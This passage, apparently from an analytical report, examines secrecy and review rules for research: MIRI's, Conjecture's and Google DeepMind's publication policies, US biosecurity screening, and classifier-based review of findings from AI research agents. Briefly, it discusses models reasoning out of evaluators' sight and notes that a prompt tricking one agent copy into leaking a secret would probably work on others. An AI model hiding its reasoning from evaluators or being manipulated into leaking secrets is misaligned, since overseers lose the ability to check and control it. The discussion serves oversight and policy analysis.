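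Safety can also be a reason for secrecy. If one company finds that an opaque design works much better, publishing that could push others to adopt it. Even a rumour might have this effect, since Pachocki voiced his worry about a race after a press report about Astra that he considered inaccurate. An evaluator who announced that a leading model now did most of its reasoning out of sight would give the public an important warning, but would also give rivals a research idea to pursue.

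The risk of a leak added by telling six more people about a design depends on how many already know it. Suppose each person who knows a design has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year. If 300 employees know, the chance of at least one leak is already about 95%, and telling six evaluators raises it by less than half a percentage point. If only ten know, it rises from about 10% to 15%. The companies restrict some information even from their own staff, so the smaller group may be more realistic for the newest designs. For older designs that hundreds of engineers work with every day, the argument for excluding METR is much weaker.

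A company could also certify an upper limit on the number of steps its model can complete between one written word and the next, without revealing the design, and promise to tell evaluators if that limit rises substantially. Rivals would learn little from a rounded figure, at least while it stayed close to what ordinary transformers can do. A single evaluator, barred from working with competitors for a year or two, could check the claim against the code.

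Without that check, evaluators would have to rely on the company's honesty. Its own researchers would be best placed to notice a false certificate, and they would need to feel safe telling someone outside the company.

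## MIRI, Conjecture and Google DeepMind: rules for holding back findings

Anthropic's rule on model architectures covers one category of information, but three other organisations have adopted rules for their researchers' results in general. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private. Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, published a policy in 2022 for sorting its projects by secrecy. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, reportedly made publishing harder in 2025. People applied these rules without a classifier, so the cases are only comparisons. They mainly show how much depends on the default, which is what happens to a finding if nobody decides what to do with it.

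### MIRI: closed unless someone decides otherwise

MIRI's *2018 update* announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because MIRI expected a specific safety benefit from doing so.

MIRI worried that it could not tell which of its insights would help people build more powerful AI, and it gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower bounds for a result instead of a single number. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so a similar insight would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but researchers used it to develop methods that can. A similar insight might take five or ten years to produce practical results, and MIRI concluded that it might have to delay some releases for a very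 long time.

Other reasons had little to do with danger. MIRI thought its researchers would make faster progress if they didn't have to explain half-formed ideas, which few outsiders seemed to want anyway. It had also noticed that they avoided whole areas of thought when they hadn't yet worked out whether an idea might help capabilities. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared. Under the new rule, a researcher could tell colleagues about an idea and put off the question of its safety until someone wanted to publish it.

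If MIRI was right, withholding findings by default can save researchers time as well as use it up. But the evidence is the researchers' own impressions, and a retreat may be productive for other reasons. Two years later, MIRI attributed much of the energy of small research retreats to their novelty and short duration.

MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to attract and assess new researchers, reduce feedback from other scientists, and give donors less to judge it by. Researchers elsewhere would miss insights they could have used, and keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships. MIRI planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment and wasn't very worried about slowing down other groups, but it expected the remaining drawbacks to apply in full. It also recognised that the later it released a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely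 they were to have duplicated the work. It still predicted that the policy would bring a "significant net speed-up".

#### The 2020 report

The work that MIRI's leaders cared about most did not speed up enough. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project sought new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than gradient descent, the usual method of training a network through many small adjustments. Soares was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, and he did not mention secrecy.

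Secrecy could still have contributed to the failure. If the theory was flawed, an outside mathematician might have found the flaw sooner. But ambitious theoretical projects often fail, and MIRI's published ideas had not attracted much useful criticism either. Without seeing the work, outsiders cannot tell whether secrecy mattered or learn which approaches to avoid.

One predicted cost is hard to see in MIRI's funding figures. By December 2020, MIRI had received more than $6 million that year, and it decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser. Over two thirds of this came from a single funder, Open Philanthropy, which could presumably ask questions in private that a small donor could not. A less well-connected group might have suffered more from the same rule.

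MIRI's senior researchers later began sharing much more of their thinking publicly. By 2024 the organisation had put policy and communications ahead of research, so the rule presumably applied to less work.

#### A former researcher's account

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before it announced the policy, but research there was already becoming secretive. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she recalls learning almost nothing about her colleagues' secret projects. Researchers were told not to even ask each other about current work, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could connect people working on similar things. Taylor also says people discouraged her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive.

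If this practice continued after 2018, it undermined one of MIRI's best arguments for the policy, which was that a closed default would let researchers talk freely among themselves. They cannot do that if they may not ask what their colleagues are doing. The executive could not fully make up for this, because matching similar projects would miss the useful connections between seemingly unrelated strands of research that had excited MIRI in its 2018 announcement.

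Taylor's post covers much more than secrecy, including a mental health crisis in 2017 that she believes the environment contributed to. Readers disputed parts of her account. One, replying to her follow-up post in the thread *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, called many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". Readers also argued over whether MIRI had been more secretive than mainstream organisations, and one answered that if mainstream policies were good enough, nobody would need MIRI. I would treat her account as good evidence that the secrecy was hard on one researcher, but as much weaker evidence of how the later policy affected everyone else.

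### Conjecture: secret, private or public

Conjecture's policy covered information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do), which it called information hazards. Conjecture expected some of its safety research to produce such information. The policy explicitly excluded information that would merely embarrass the company.

Conjecture did not trust its whole staff to keep a secret. *Conjecture internal infohazard policy*, a copy of the policy posted on a forum, explains why with a short calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to 21%.

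Conjecture therefore classed every project as public, private or secret. Staff could discuss a public project with anyone, within reason, and a private one only with members of named groups. For a secret project, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* required a written list of everyone who knew about it, including any outsiders. The list had to include the "appointed infohazard coordinator", who was then Connor Leahy, the head of the company.

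The coordinator and the project's leader chose the secrecy level together at the start. Anyone could ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Anyone could also propose a change of level later, but they had the burden of proof, which made secrecy harder to end than to start.

#### One result, step by step

Suppose a Conjecture researcher on a public interpretability project is studying how a small model stores facts. She finds that a fifth of the model's components contribute nothing, and that training without them costs a fifth less. The saving might also apply to large models, so the finding could be a hazard.

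Under the policy, researchers who were in doubt were supposed to assume there was a risk and talk privately to the project leader or the coordinator. They could split off a secret project for the cheaper training method and leave the work on facts public. They would first discuss what information the new project covered, where it was already written down, who knew about it and who needed to. The researcher would then move her notes to a restricted folder and, where possible, discuss the method in person instead of in writing.

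Suppose she then wants help from an engineer. She would first discuss it with the project leader, then tell everyone already on the list and give them a chance to object. The coordinator would settle any objection. He could veto the engineer even if everyone else agreed, but was supposed to do so only if he knew something they didn't.

A month later, tests show that the saving disappears in larger models. Every member and the coordinator would have to agree to make the project private. Making it public after that would require every member to agree again, plus the approval of a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. The policy set no deadline for these decisions, although Conjecture planned to review the policy itself every quarter.

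The unanimity requirement matters more as a project grows. If each person independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to make the finding private, a team of three and the coordinator would all agree about two thirds of the time, but a team of ten and the coordinator would all agree less than a third of the time. A larger team makes a leak more likely and a harmless finding harder to release.

#### Comments on the policy

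One commenter on the forum called this problem a minor bug. Another found the consensus requirement worrying in an organisation that needed to move fast. The second commenter was also concerned that the coordinator had great power over projects without being in constant contact with them. If he was slow to answer, a team might share its work with three useful colleagues much later than it could have, and the project might take two months longer than necessary. The commenter wanted the coordinator to treat quick replies as part of the job.

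Another reader complained that the document was mostly about process. Apart from five short examples, it gave little help in deciding whether an idea was hazardous. A laboratory with a classifier would have the same problem, because someone has to define what the classifier should flag.

Conjecture acknowledged that sharing information makes people better at alignment research and that keeping secrets can take an emotional toll. This was also a security problem, because stressed or isolated employees are more likely to reveal secrets. Conjecture would dismiss anyone who leaked a secret intentionally, including senior leaders, but promised to be lenient about honest mistakes in the first few months. It offered staff two colleagues to confide in and considered assigning at least two people to every secret project.

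One commenter asked for a follow-up after six months but noted that Conjecture might struggle to write one without revealing something. No follow-up appears to be public, so there is no evidence of how many projects became secret or how long any took to be released.

### Google DeepMind: a delay of up to six months

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists at Google DeepMind, reported that the laboratory had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for papers. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relays the sources' explanation that the aim was to protect the company's lead. MIRI and Conjecture, by contrast, aimed to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

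The reported terms included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, management held some papers for up to six months and blocked others from publication.

According to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, a current researcher told the newspaper it was unthinkable that DeepMind would release the Transformer paper today. Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and its design became the basis of most language models, including those of Google's competitors. A former researcher complained that the company now cared more about products than about sharing results for the public good. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI firm Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily under the new rules.

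Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind said in response that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research. Her August 2026 article mentions no relaxation of the rules. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, from January 2026, describes other companies also keeping private some research that they might once have published, which slows the exchange of ideas.

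#### Were safety papers affected?

None of these reports names a safety paper that DeepMind delayed. But according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the laboratory had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Finding weaknesses in models is a large part of safety research, so the review could easily stop a safety paper even if nobody thought it would help build stronger systems. Conjecture's policy would have given no grounds for holding back such a paper, because it excluded reputational harm as a reason.

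The capability side of the review could also catch safety papers. Rohin Shah, DeepMind's head of AGI safety and alignment, told 80,000 Hours that the kind of alignment research he favours "looks very, very, very similar to capabilities research". He was giving his own view while discussing how easily AI could automate both kinds of work. If the two are that similar, reviewers looking for commercially valuable techniques will find some in safety papers.

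DeepMind's safety team has continued to publish. In one later paper, Shah and colleagues trained models to resist flattery and manipulative prompts. But published papers don't show how many others DeepMind delayed or its researchers decided not to write.

#### Departures

The only figures anyone has connected with the publication rules concern hiring and departures. Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff through public information, found that DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23, DeepMind made 49% of all such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but three years later its share was only 18.6%. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter rules, and his researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's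 main attractions.

I doubt the rules explain much of the decline. The current and former staff Nolan interviewed blamed higher pay elsewhere, low morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. Her figures compare only the start and end of a period of about three years, so readers cannot tell whether the decline began before the rules changed. Of those who left in the latest year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, and at least two of those companies guard their own research closely. Someone who left mainly to publish freely would be more likely to choose a university. Some departing researchers wanted more open-ended work, but a shift towards products could have driven them out even if every paper had appeared on time.

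### Closed and open defaults

The three arrangements differ most in what happens when nobody acts.

| | MIRI, 2018 | Conjecture, 2022 | Google DeepMind, reported in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Closed | Secret for new projects that could conceivably advance capabilities | Open after review, but strategic papers wait |
| Who decides | Not specified in the announcement | Project leader and coordinator at first; later also project members and trusted outsiders | Management |
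| Time limit | None | None | Six months for embargoed papers, none for those refused |
| Route of appeal | None described | Anyone may propose a change of level | None reported |

Under a closed default, a harmless finding stays private until someone makes the effort to release it. Nobody has to review it, so no queue forms, and nobody has judged it harmless, so nobody records a false positive. A manager might see no complaints about delay and conclude that the policy does little harm. MIRI's 2018 announcement shows how a harmless finding can go unreleased. Soares mentioned that he had solved the original version of a problem from MIRI's research agenda, and that a paper would be out "soon", or "at least, eventually", because he no longer spent much time writing papers. Nothing suggests that anyone thought this result was dangerous.

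Under an open default, findings are published unless someone notices a danger and stops them, so a dangerous finding can be released if the reviewers are careless or too busy. This is the better default when most findings are harmless and a leak would do limited damage. A closed default makes more sense when a single leak could be very harmful and few outsiders would have used the findings anyway, which is roughly how MIRI saw its own position.

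The embargo falls between the two. A fixed date limits how long a harmless paper can wait, as a decision deadline does in a review queue, and lets researchers plan around it. It also suits a company that wants a head start, since a six-month lead is valuable even if everyone learns the technique afterwards. It works much less well for a finding that will still be dangerous in six months. But a case-by-case decision can take just as long. MIRI reportedly took almost six months to decide to release logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, and that was before it adopted the closed default.

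None of the three organisations compared similar teams under different rules. MIRI introduced its rule soon after starting a new research programme, and DeepMind tightened its review while turning towards products, so a change in output or staffing could have come from the new rules or from the change in direction. A laboratory that runs automated research could isolate the effect of a rule by giving two groups of agents the same safety problems, letting one group share everything while the other waits for approval, and comparing their results after a week.

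#### When agents produce the findings

A closed default withholds many more harmless results when agents do the research. MIRI's staff could discuss the few results they thought worth releasing. The laboratory in the worked example produces 400 outputs a week and can review 50. If it released nothing without review, at least 350 outputs a week would stay closed, and about 343 of those would be harmless. At the 90% setting, its classifier holds only about 46 outputs a week.

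A six-month embargo also spans many more rounds of research for agents than for people. Chen and colleagues' agents worked in runs of at most 48 hours, so an outside team that needed an embargoed method could have completed about 90 consecutive runs before the method was published.

Some of the problems that secrecy causes for human researchers would shrink if AI agents did the work. An agent doesn't resign because it can't publish, and although a person can't forget an idea on request, a laboratory can start a new copy of an agent without the restricted material. The people who supervise the agents would still face these problems, because they would know the secrets and might want to publish the work or discuss it with friends.

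Several of Conjecture's safeguards would also stop working. Agents communicate in text, so they cannot share a finding without writing it down, and the laboratory would have to protect their logs instead. Unanimous agreement among ten copies of one model is little better than a single opinion. Conjecture's leak calculation assumes that people fail independently, but a prompt that tricks one copy into revealing a secret will probably work on the others. Shortening the list of agents with access would therefore protect a secret less than the calculation suggests. The laboratory would have to rely more on controlling what each agent can read and where it can send messages.

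## Screening rules in biology: what they cost research

MIRI, Conjecture and Google DeepMind published almost nothing that would show how their rules affected their research, but better figures exist in biology. The US government has restricted work on dangerous pathogens since the 1990s, and one group of researchers compared the field's output per dollar before and after the rules became stricter. A review of "gain-of-function" grants that began in 2025 shows how a loosely worded definition works in practice. Both cases are only analogies for automated safety research, because these rules mainly restrict pathogens and experiments, and people apply them without a classifier.

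### The rules on select agents

Select agents are pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin, that the US government considers a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The first rules took effect in 1997 and required laboratories to register only if they sent or received an agent. In 2001, anthrax spores sent through the post infected 22 people and killed five of them. The FBI asked which laboratories held the strain, but the official list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that only kept samples did not have to register.

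Congress passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that made laboratories register any select agent they possessed and required a security check for everyone with access. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) reviews this history and the evidence on the rules' effects. Morse was not a neutral judge, because he wrote from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps enforce the rules, and had co-chaired the committee that designed the original framework.

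Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported that compliance was expected to cost each of more than 1,500 institutions between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year.

### Papers per million dollars

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for the laws' effects in published papers on anthrax and Ebola. They excluded papers that the rules would not have affected, such as review articles, and used two databases of federal funding to calculate the number of papers per million dollars. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that can cause pneumonia but is not a select agent. Morse reports the averages, and the last column is calculated from them.

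| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues describe this as roughly a two- to five-fold increase in the cost of select-agent research. But *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive. If whatever raised their cost affected all three organisms equally, the remaining increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

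By most other measures, the field did well. After 2002 it had more papers, more authors and more participating organisations, and the work did not become concentrated in a few large institutions. Paper counts alone would not have shown any harm from the rules.

The effects on collaboration were mixed. US organisations worked together more. Papers written with foreign colleagues increased for Ebola but decreased for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, reported that US laboratories working on either pathogen were collaborating less with laboratories abroad, but the original paper's abstract supports this only for that part of anthrax research. The decline there is odd, because the rules were strictest for live bacteria. Institutions may have become cautious about work that the rules barely restricted, or the decline may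 have had another cause.

### What else could explain the increase

Morse argues that the rules alone cannot explain the higher cost. Dias and colleagues did not consider whether the type of research had changed, or how much more laboratories were paying for animals and high-containment animal studies. Universities were also making scientists pay more of their own salaries from grants, although this should have affected *Klebsiella* research too.

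The sudden increase in funding may matter even more. US biodefence spending rose from about $700 million in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002, and papers appear years after the money. Suppose a field receives $10 million a year, and each million produces 17 papers three years later. If funding jumps to $50 million, the field will still publish only 170 papers a year for the next three years, or 3.4 per million. That looks like a five-fold loss of efficiency, although researchers are as productive as before. The effect would disappear once the new projects started to publish, so it can explain only part of a longer decline.

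It is also unclear why the cost per paper rose more than twice as much for anthrax as for Ebola, since the same laws covered both. Anthrax may have attracted more of the new money after the attacks, which would favour the funding explanation. But Ebola researchers already worked under the highest level of containment, so the new rules may have changed less for them.

Interviews provide more direct evidence that the rules slowed research. Some scientists told Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, that the paperwork had doubled the time their work took. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant that getting clearance for her laboratory took about a month in 1998 but six to nine months by 2010, though the Army had added requirements of its own. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades.

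If work really took twice as long with the same staff, that could explain most of the increase for Ebola but less than half of the increase for anthrax. The rules very probably made this research slower and more expensive, but as an estimate of their effect, the five-fold figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

### What the study cannot say about attacks

Dias and colleagues measured costs, but a laboratory using their result to set a threshold would also need to know how many attacks the rules prevented. Morse cites 727 reports of lost or released agents between 2004 and 2010, none of which involved theft. This is only limited evidence that the rules prevented theft, because even if thefts happened at random once every 28 months on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in seven years. There is also no good earlier figure for comparison, because laboratories did not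 then have to register what they held.

The rules may also do little against some of the most likely attackers. The FBI identified a researcher with 30 years at an Army laboratory as the sender of the anthrax letters, and such a person might well have passed a security check. People with some training in microbiology can also isolate many select agents from nature. This doesn't prove that the rules failed, since other attackers may have given up when they could no longer order samples.

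Most of the researchers burdened by the rules still wanted some control. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators said that these agents should be regulated. The survey probably missed people who had already left the field because of the rules.

### The 2025 review of gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen a new or stronger property, such as the ability to spread more easily. An executive order of 5 May 2025 required federal agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" research of this kind until a new policy was ready. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, then had to identify which projects the order covered.

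NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 7 May, first told scientists to look for potentially dangerous work among their own projects. On 18 June, NIH (2025) gave them until 30 June to report anything the agency had not found itself, and ruled out exceptions for work that met the definition. The University of Michigan (2025) asked its faculty to respond by 25 June, which left them a week to decide whether the order covered their research.

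NIH also searched its own grants. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed the projects that could meet the definition, then removed those they judged did not. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, made them submit the full list for a temporary pause. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said the staff had "inappropriately made an assessment".

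The public figures are incomplete. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards, more than earlier press reports had suggested. In his letter to the White House, Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension, and it is unclear how many of those concerned tuberculosis.

There also seems to be no public count of projects that NIH has since cleared. More than a year later, on 28 July 2026, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) stated that all research identified under the 2025 notices remained paused until NIH had set its own requirements. Because no procedure for clearing a project existed yet, μ in the queue formula was zero, and the delay had little to do with how fast reviewers worked.

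#### The officials' case and the scientists'

Officials worried about a rare event with enormous consequences. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which announced the new policy, described research that could "significantly endanger American lives". Officials can resume a paused grant, but they can't undo the escape of a virus that has started to spread.

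There was also reason to distrust the earlier screening. Reason (2025) reported that the previous review panel had seen only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. Under the rules that followed in 2024, funding agencies would still have decided which experiments needed the tougher review. A funder that wants its projects to succeed may refer too few of them. But the small number of referrals could also mean that few projects were dangerous, and nobody appears to have checked a sample of the projects that weren't referred.

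Infectious disease experts warned that limiting carefully regulated research could weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The Treatment Action Group described the suspended tuberculosis projects as basic studies of the bacterium and the immune system, meant to find new targets for drugs and vaccines.

Twelve of those awards fell under the order's category for making a pathogen resistant to treatment. Tuberculosis researchers often grow the bacterium in the presence of a drug to find out which mutations let it survive, and doctors can then test patients for those mutations. The category, read literally, covers this work. But resistant tuberculosis already circulates among patients, so a resistant sample in a secure laboratory adds much less danger than a newly transmissible strain of bird flu would.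 Distinguishing the two cases requires judging their consequences, and NIH had rebuked its staff for making judgements at that stage.

The officials' case is strongest for a short pause. If experts had examined the full list within a month, catching one dangerous project that the staff had wrongly removed might have justified a few hundred needless suspensions. The same list is much harder to defend when the pause lasts more than a year.

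### US policy at the end of 2026

The new policy, dated 20 July 2026, came more than 14 months after the order. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious (United States Government, 2026). Agencies may still fund a second category, "potential" dangerous research, once an independent body has confirmed that it does not fall in the prohibited category.

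A tuberculosis researcher with a borderline proposal would first write a short analysis of risks and benefits with a committee of at least five experts at her university. If the agency wanted to fund the project, she and the committee would prepare a full assessment and a plan for avoiding the prohibited outcomes. The independent body would then have 90 days to make a recommendation, "to the extent practicable". A 30-day route is available only for declared emergencies and matters of national security.

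The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to set up the independent body and until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. Even if the agencies met their deadlines, a project suspended at the start of July 2025 would have waited more than 16 months for its review to begin. If the review took the full 90 days, the project would have been suspended for more than 19 months, about a third of a five-year grant.

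In the autumn, NIH also revived a network that studies emerging diseases but banned it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, a restriction researchers considered at odds with the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which closed on 19 October, proposed extending biosafety rules to all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research".

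### How a vague definition produces more flags

The old US policies relied mostly on lists of pathogens. A scientist can check a list in seconds, but it omits anything its compilers did not think of. The new policy applies a general definition to any biological agent. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for a campaign group that opposes risky virology, praised the case-by-case review of grey areas because no list can cover everything biologists might do.

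The drawback is that many more people have to make uncertain judgements. Research counts as having "the potential" for a prohibited outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". Experts could reasonably put that threshold anywhere between 1% and 10%. Institutions have to check all their life sciences research against the criteria, including work that nobody has ever thought dangerous (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026).

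The policy encourages researchers to flag generously because it penalises them for missing dangerous work but not for flagging too much. A researcher who fails to recognise and report such work can lose current funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the government may treat one person's violation as the institution's. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless, which would produce the evidence about misses that most screening systems lack.

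Suppose a university has 500 federal grants in the life sciences. A needless flag delays one grant by six months, a loss of half a grant-year, while a missed dangerous project could make the whole university ineligible for five years, a loss of 2,500 grant-years. Under the basic rule for setting a threshold, the university should flag any project with more than a 0.02% chance of being judged dangerous later. If it expected the full penalty in only one of every 100 missed cases, the threshold would still be about 2%.

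Such a low threshold would do little harm if the definition were clear. If two of 100 projects were dangerous and staff could identify them with certainty, they would flag only those two, however harsh the penalty. But if vague wording left a 3% chance that each of 40 other projects counted as dangerous, staff would flag 42.

The NIH review is weaker evidence of this than it may appear, because the institute's staff shortened their list and the over-flagging came from an order. Still, employees who have seen colleagues publicly rebuked for removing projects from the list will probably remove fewer next time.

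The select-agent rules offer better evidence. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed researchers, safety staff and companies about the costs of biosecurity rules. In 2017, regulators began requiring laboratories to validate their methods for killing dangerous samples. In their guidance, they encouraged laboratories to make the remaining risk "as low as realistically possible" but did not define how low was enough. Local safety committees asked for clarification, and laboratories repeated experiments on methods they already used, though the rule did not explicitly require this. Most institutions also put visiting scientists through their own clearance programme, even if the visitor's home institution had already cleared them, partly to limit the host institution's liability.

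These interviews show that cautious over-compliance happens, but not how common it is. Berger and colleagues spoke to a limited number of people and did not try to measure the costs.

### Researchers who leave

Berger and colleagues also heard that delays led some researchers to switch to work the rules did not cover. Many laboratories let their registration lapse after the rules changed in 2005, and others gave it up after 2012, largely because of the cost of security and staff vetting. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreign scientists because they could not afford to pay them during the months it took to get clearance.

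Delays in clearance do more harm when researchers don't know how long they will last. A researcher who knows that clearance will take six months can plan other work for that time. Without a date, they may lose part of their grant, because scientists can carry over only a limited share of a year's money. This helps explain why a researcher might prefer a less important topic that needs no approval.

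The publication data only partly fit this account. Dias and colleagues found that authors left select-agent research at a higher rate after 2002, but found no such increase for *Klebsiella*. Many new authors also arrived, though, and Morse suggests that many of those who left may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. A few prominent scientists publicly abandoned the work. University officials told Berger and colleagues that they had not seen anyone quit to avoid the intrusive personal assessments, but they thought frustration contributed to some departures.

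More people entered the field than left it while the government was spending billions of dollars on it. The same rules might have shrunk a field with a flat budget. The researchers whose grants NIH paused in 2025 have had no comparable increase in funding, but nobody seems to have counted how many have moved to other topics.

### Would this happen with AI agents?

The size of the cost increase in biology does not carry over to automated safety research. Much of the money went on guards, cameras and walls, which an AI laboratory does not need for a review queue. The select-agent rules also left scientists free to publish their results, so papers per dollar was a reasonable measure of output. An AI laboratory that withheld its agents' findings would publish less even if the research went just as well, so a fairer measure would be the number of confirmed results its safety teams could use.

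Fear of punishment, such as losing a grant, can make a classifier more cautious only through the people who label its training data. In the worked example, reviewers at the 90% setting receive about 39 harmless items and seven relevant ones each week. If they marked a quarter of the harmless items as relevant because nobody would blame them for it, more than half of the "relevant" examples available for retraining would be wrong. The next version of the classifier would then flag more harmless work of the same kind. Clear written rules with examples of harmless work would help, as they did when Anthropic revised its biology classifier.

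Agents could drift away from a restricted topic, even though they do not leave a field in frustration. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study read a shared leaderboard before choosing what to try next. If a screen kept flagged methods off the leaderboard, other agents would mostly build on methods that had passed, and a promising but sensitive approach might get little further attention. Nobody appears to have tested this. A laboratory could prevent this drift by reserving some agents for the restricted topic and letting them see the results that the screen held back.

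The agents' supervisors could still leave, as some biologists did, if their results were often held in review for an unknown time. Each departure could also matter more than in biology, because when one supervisor drops a topic, several agents may stop working on it. Management would notice a resignation, but it could easily miss supervisors who stay and choose topics that never trigger the classifier, unless it tracked how many new projects started in each area.
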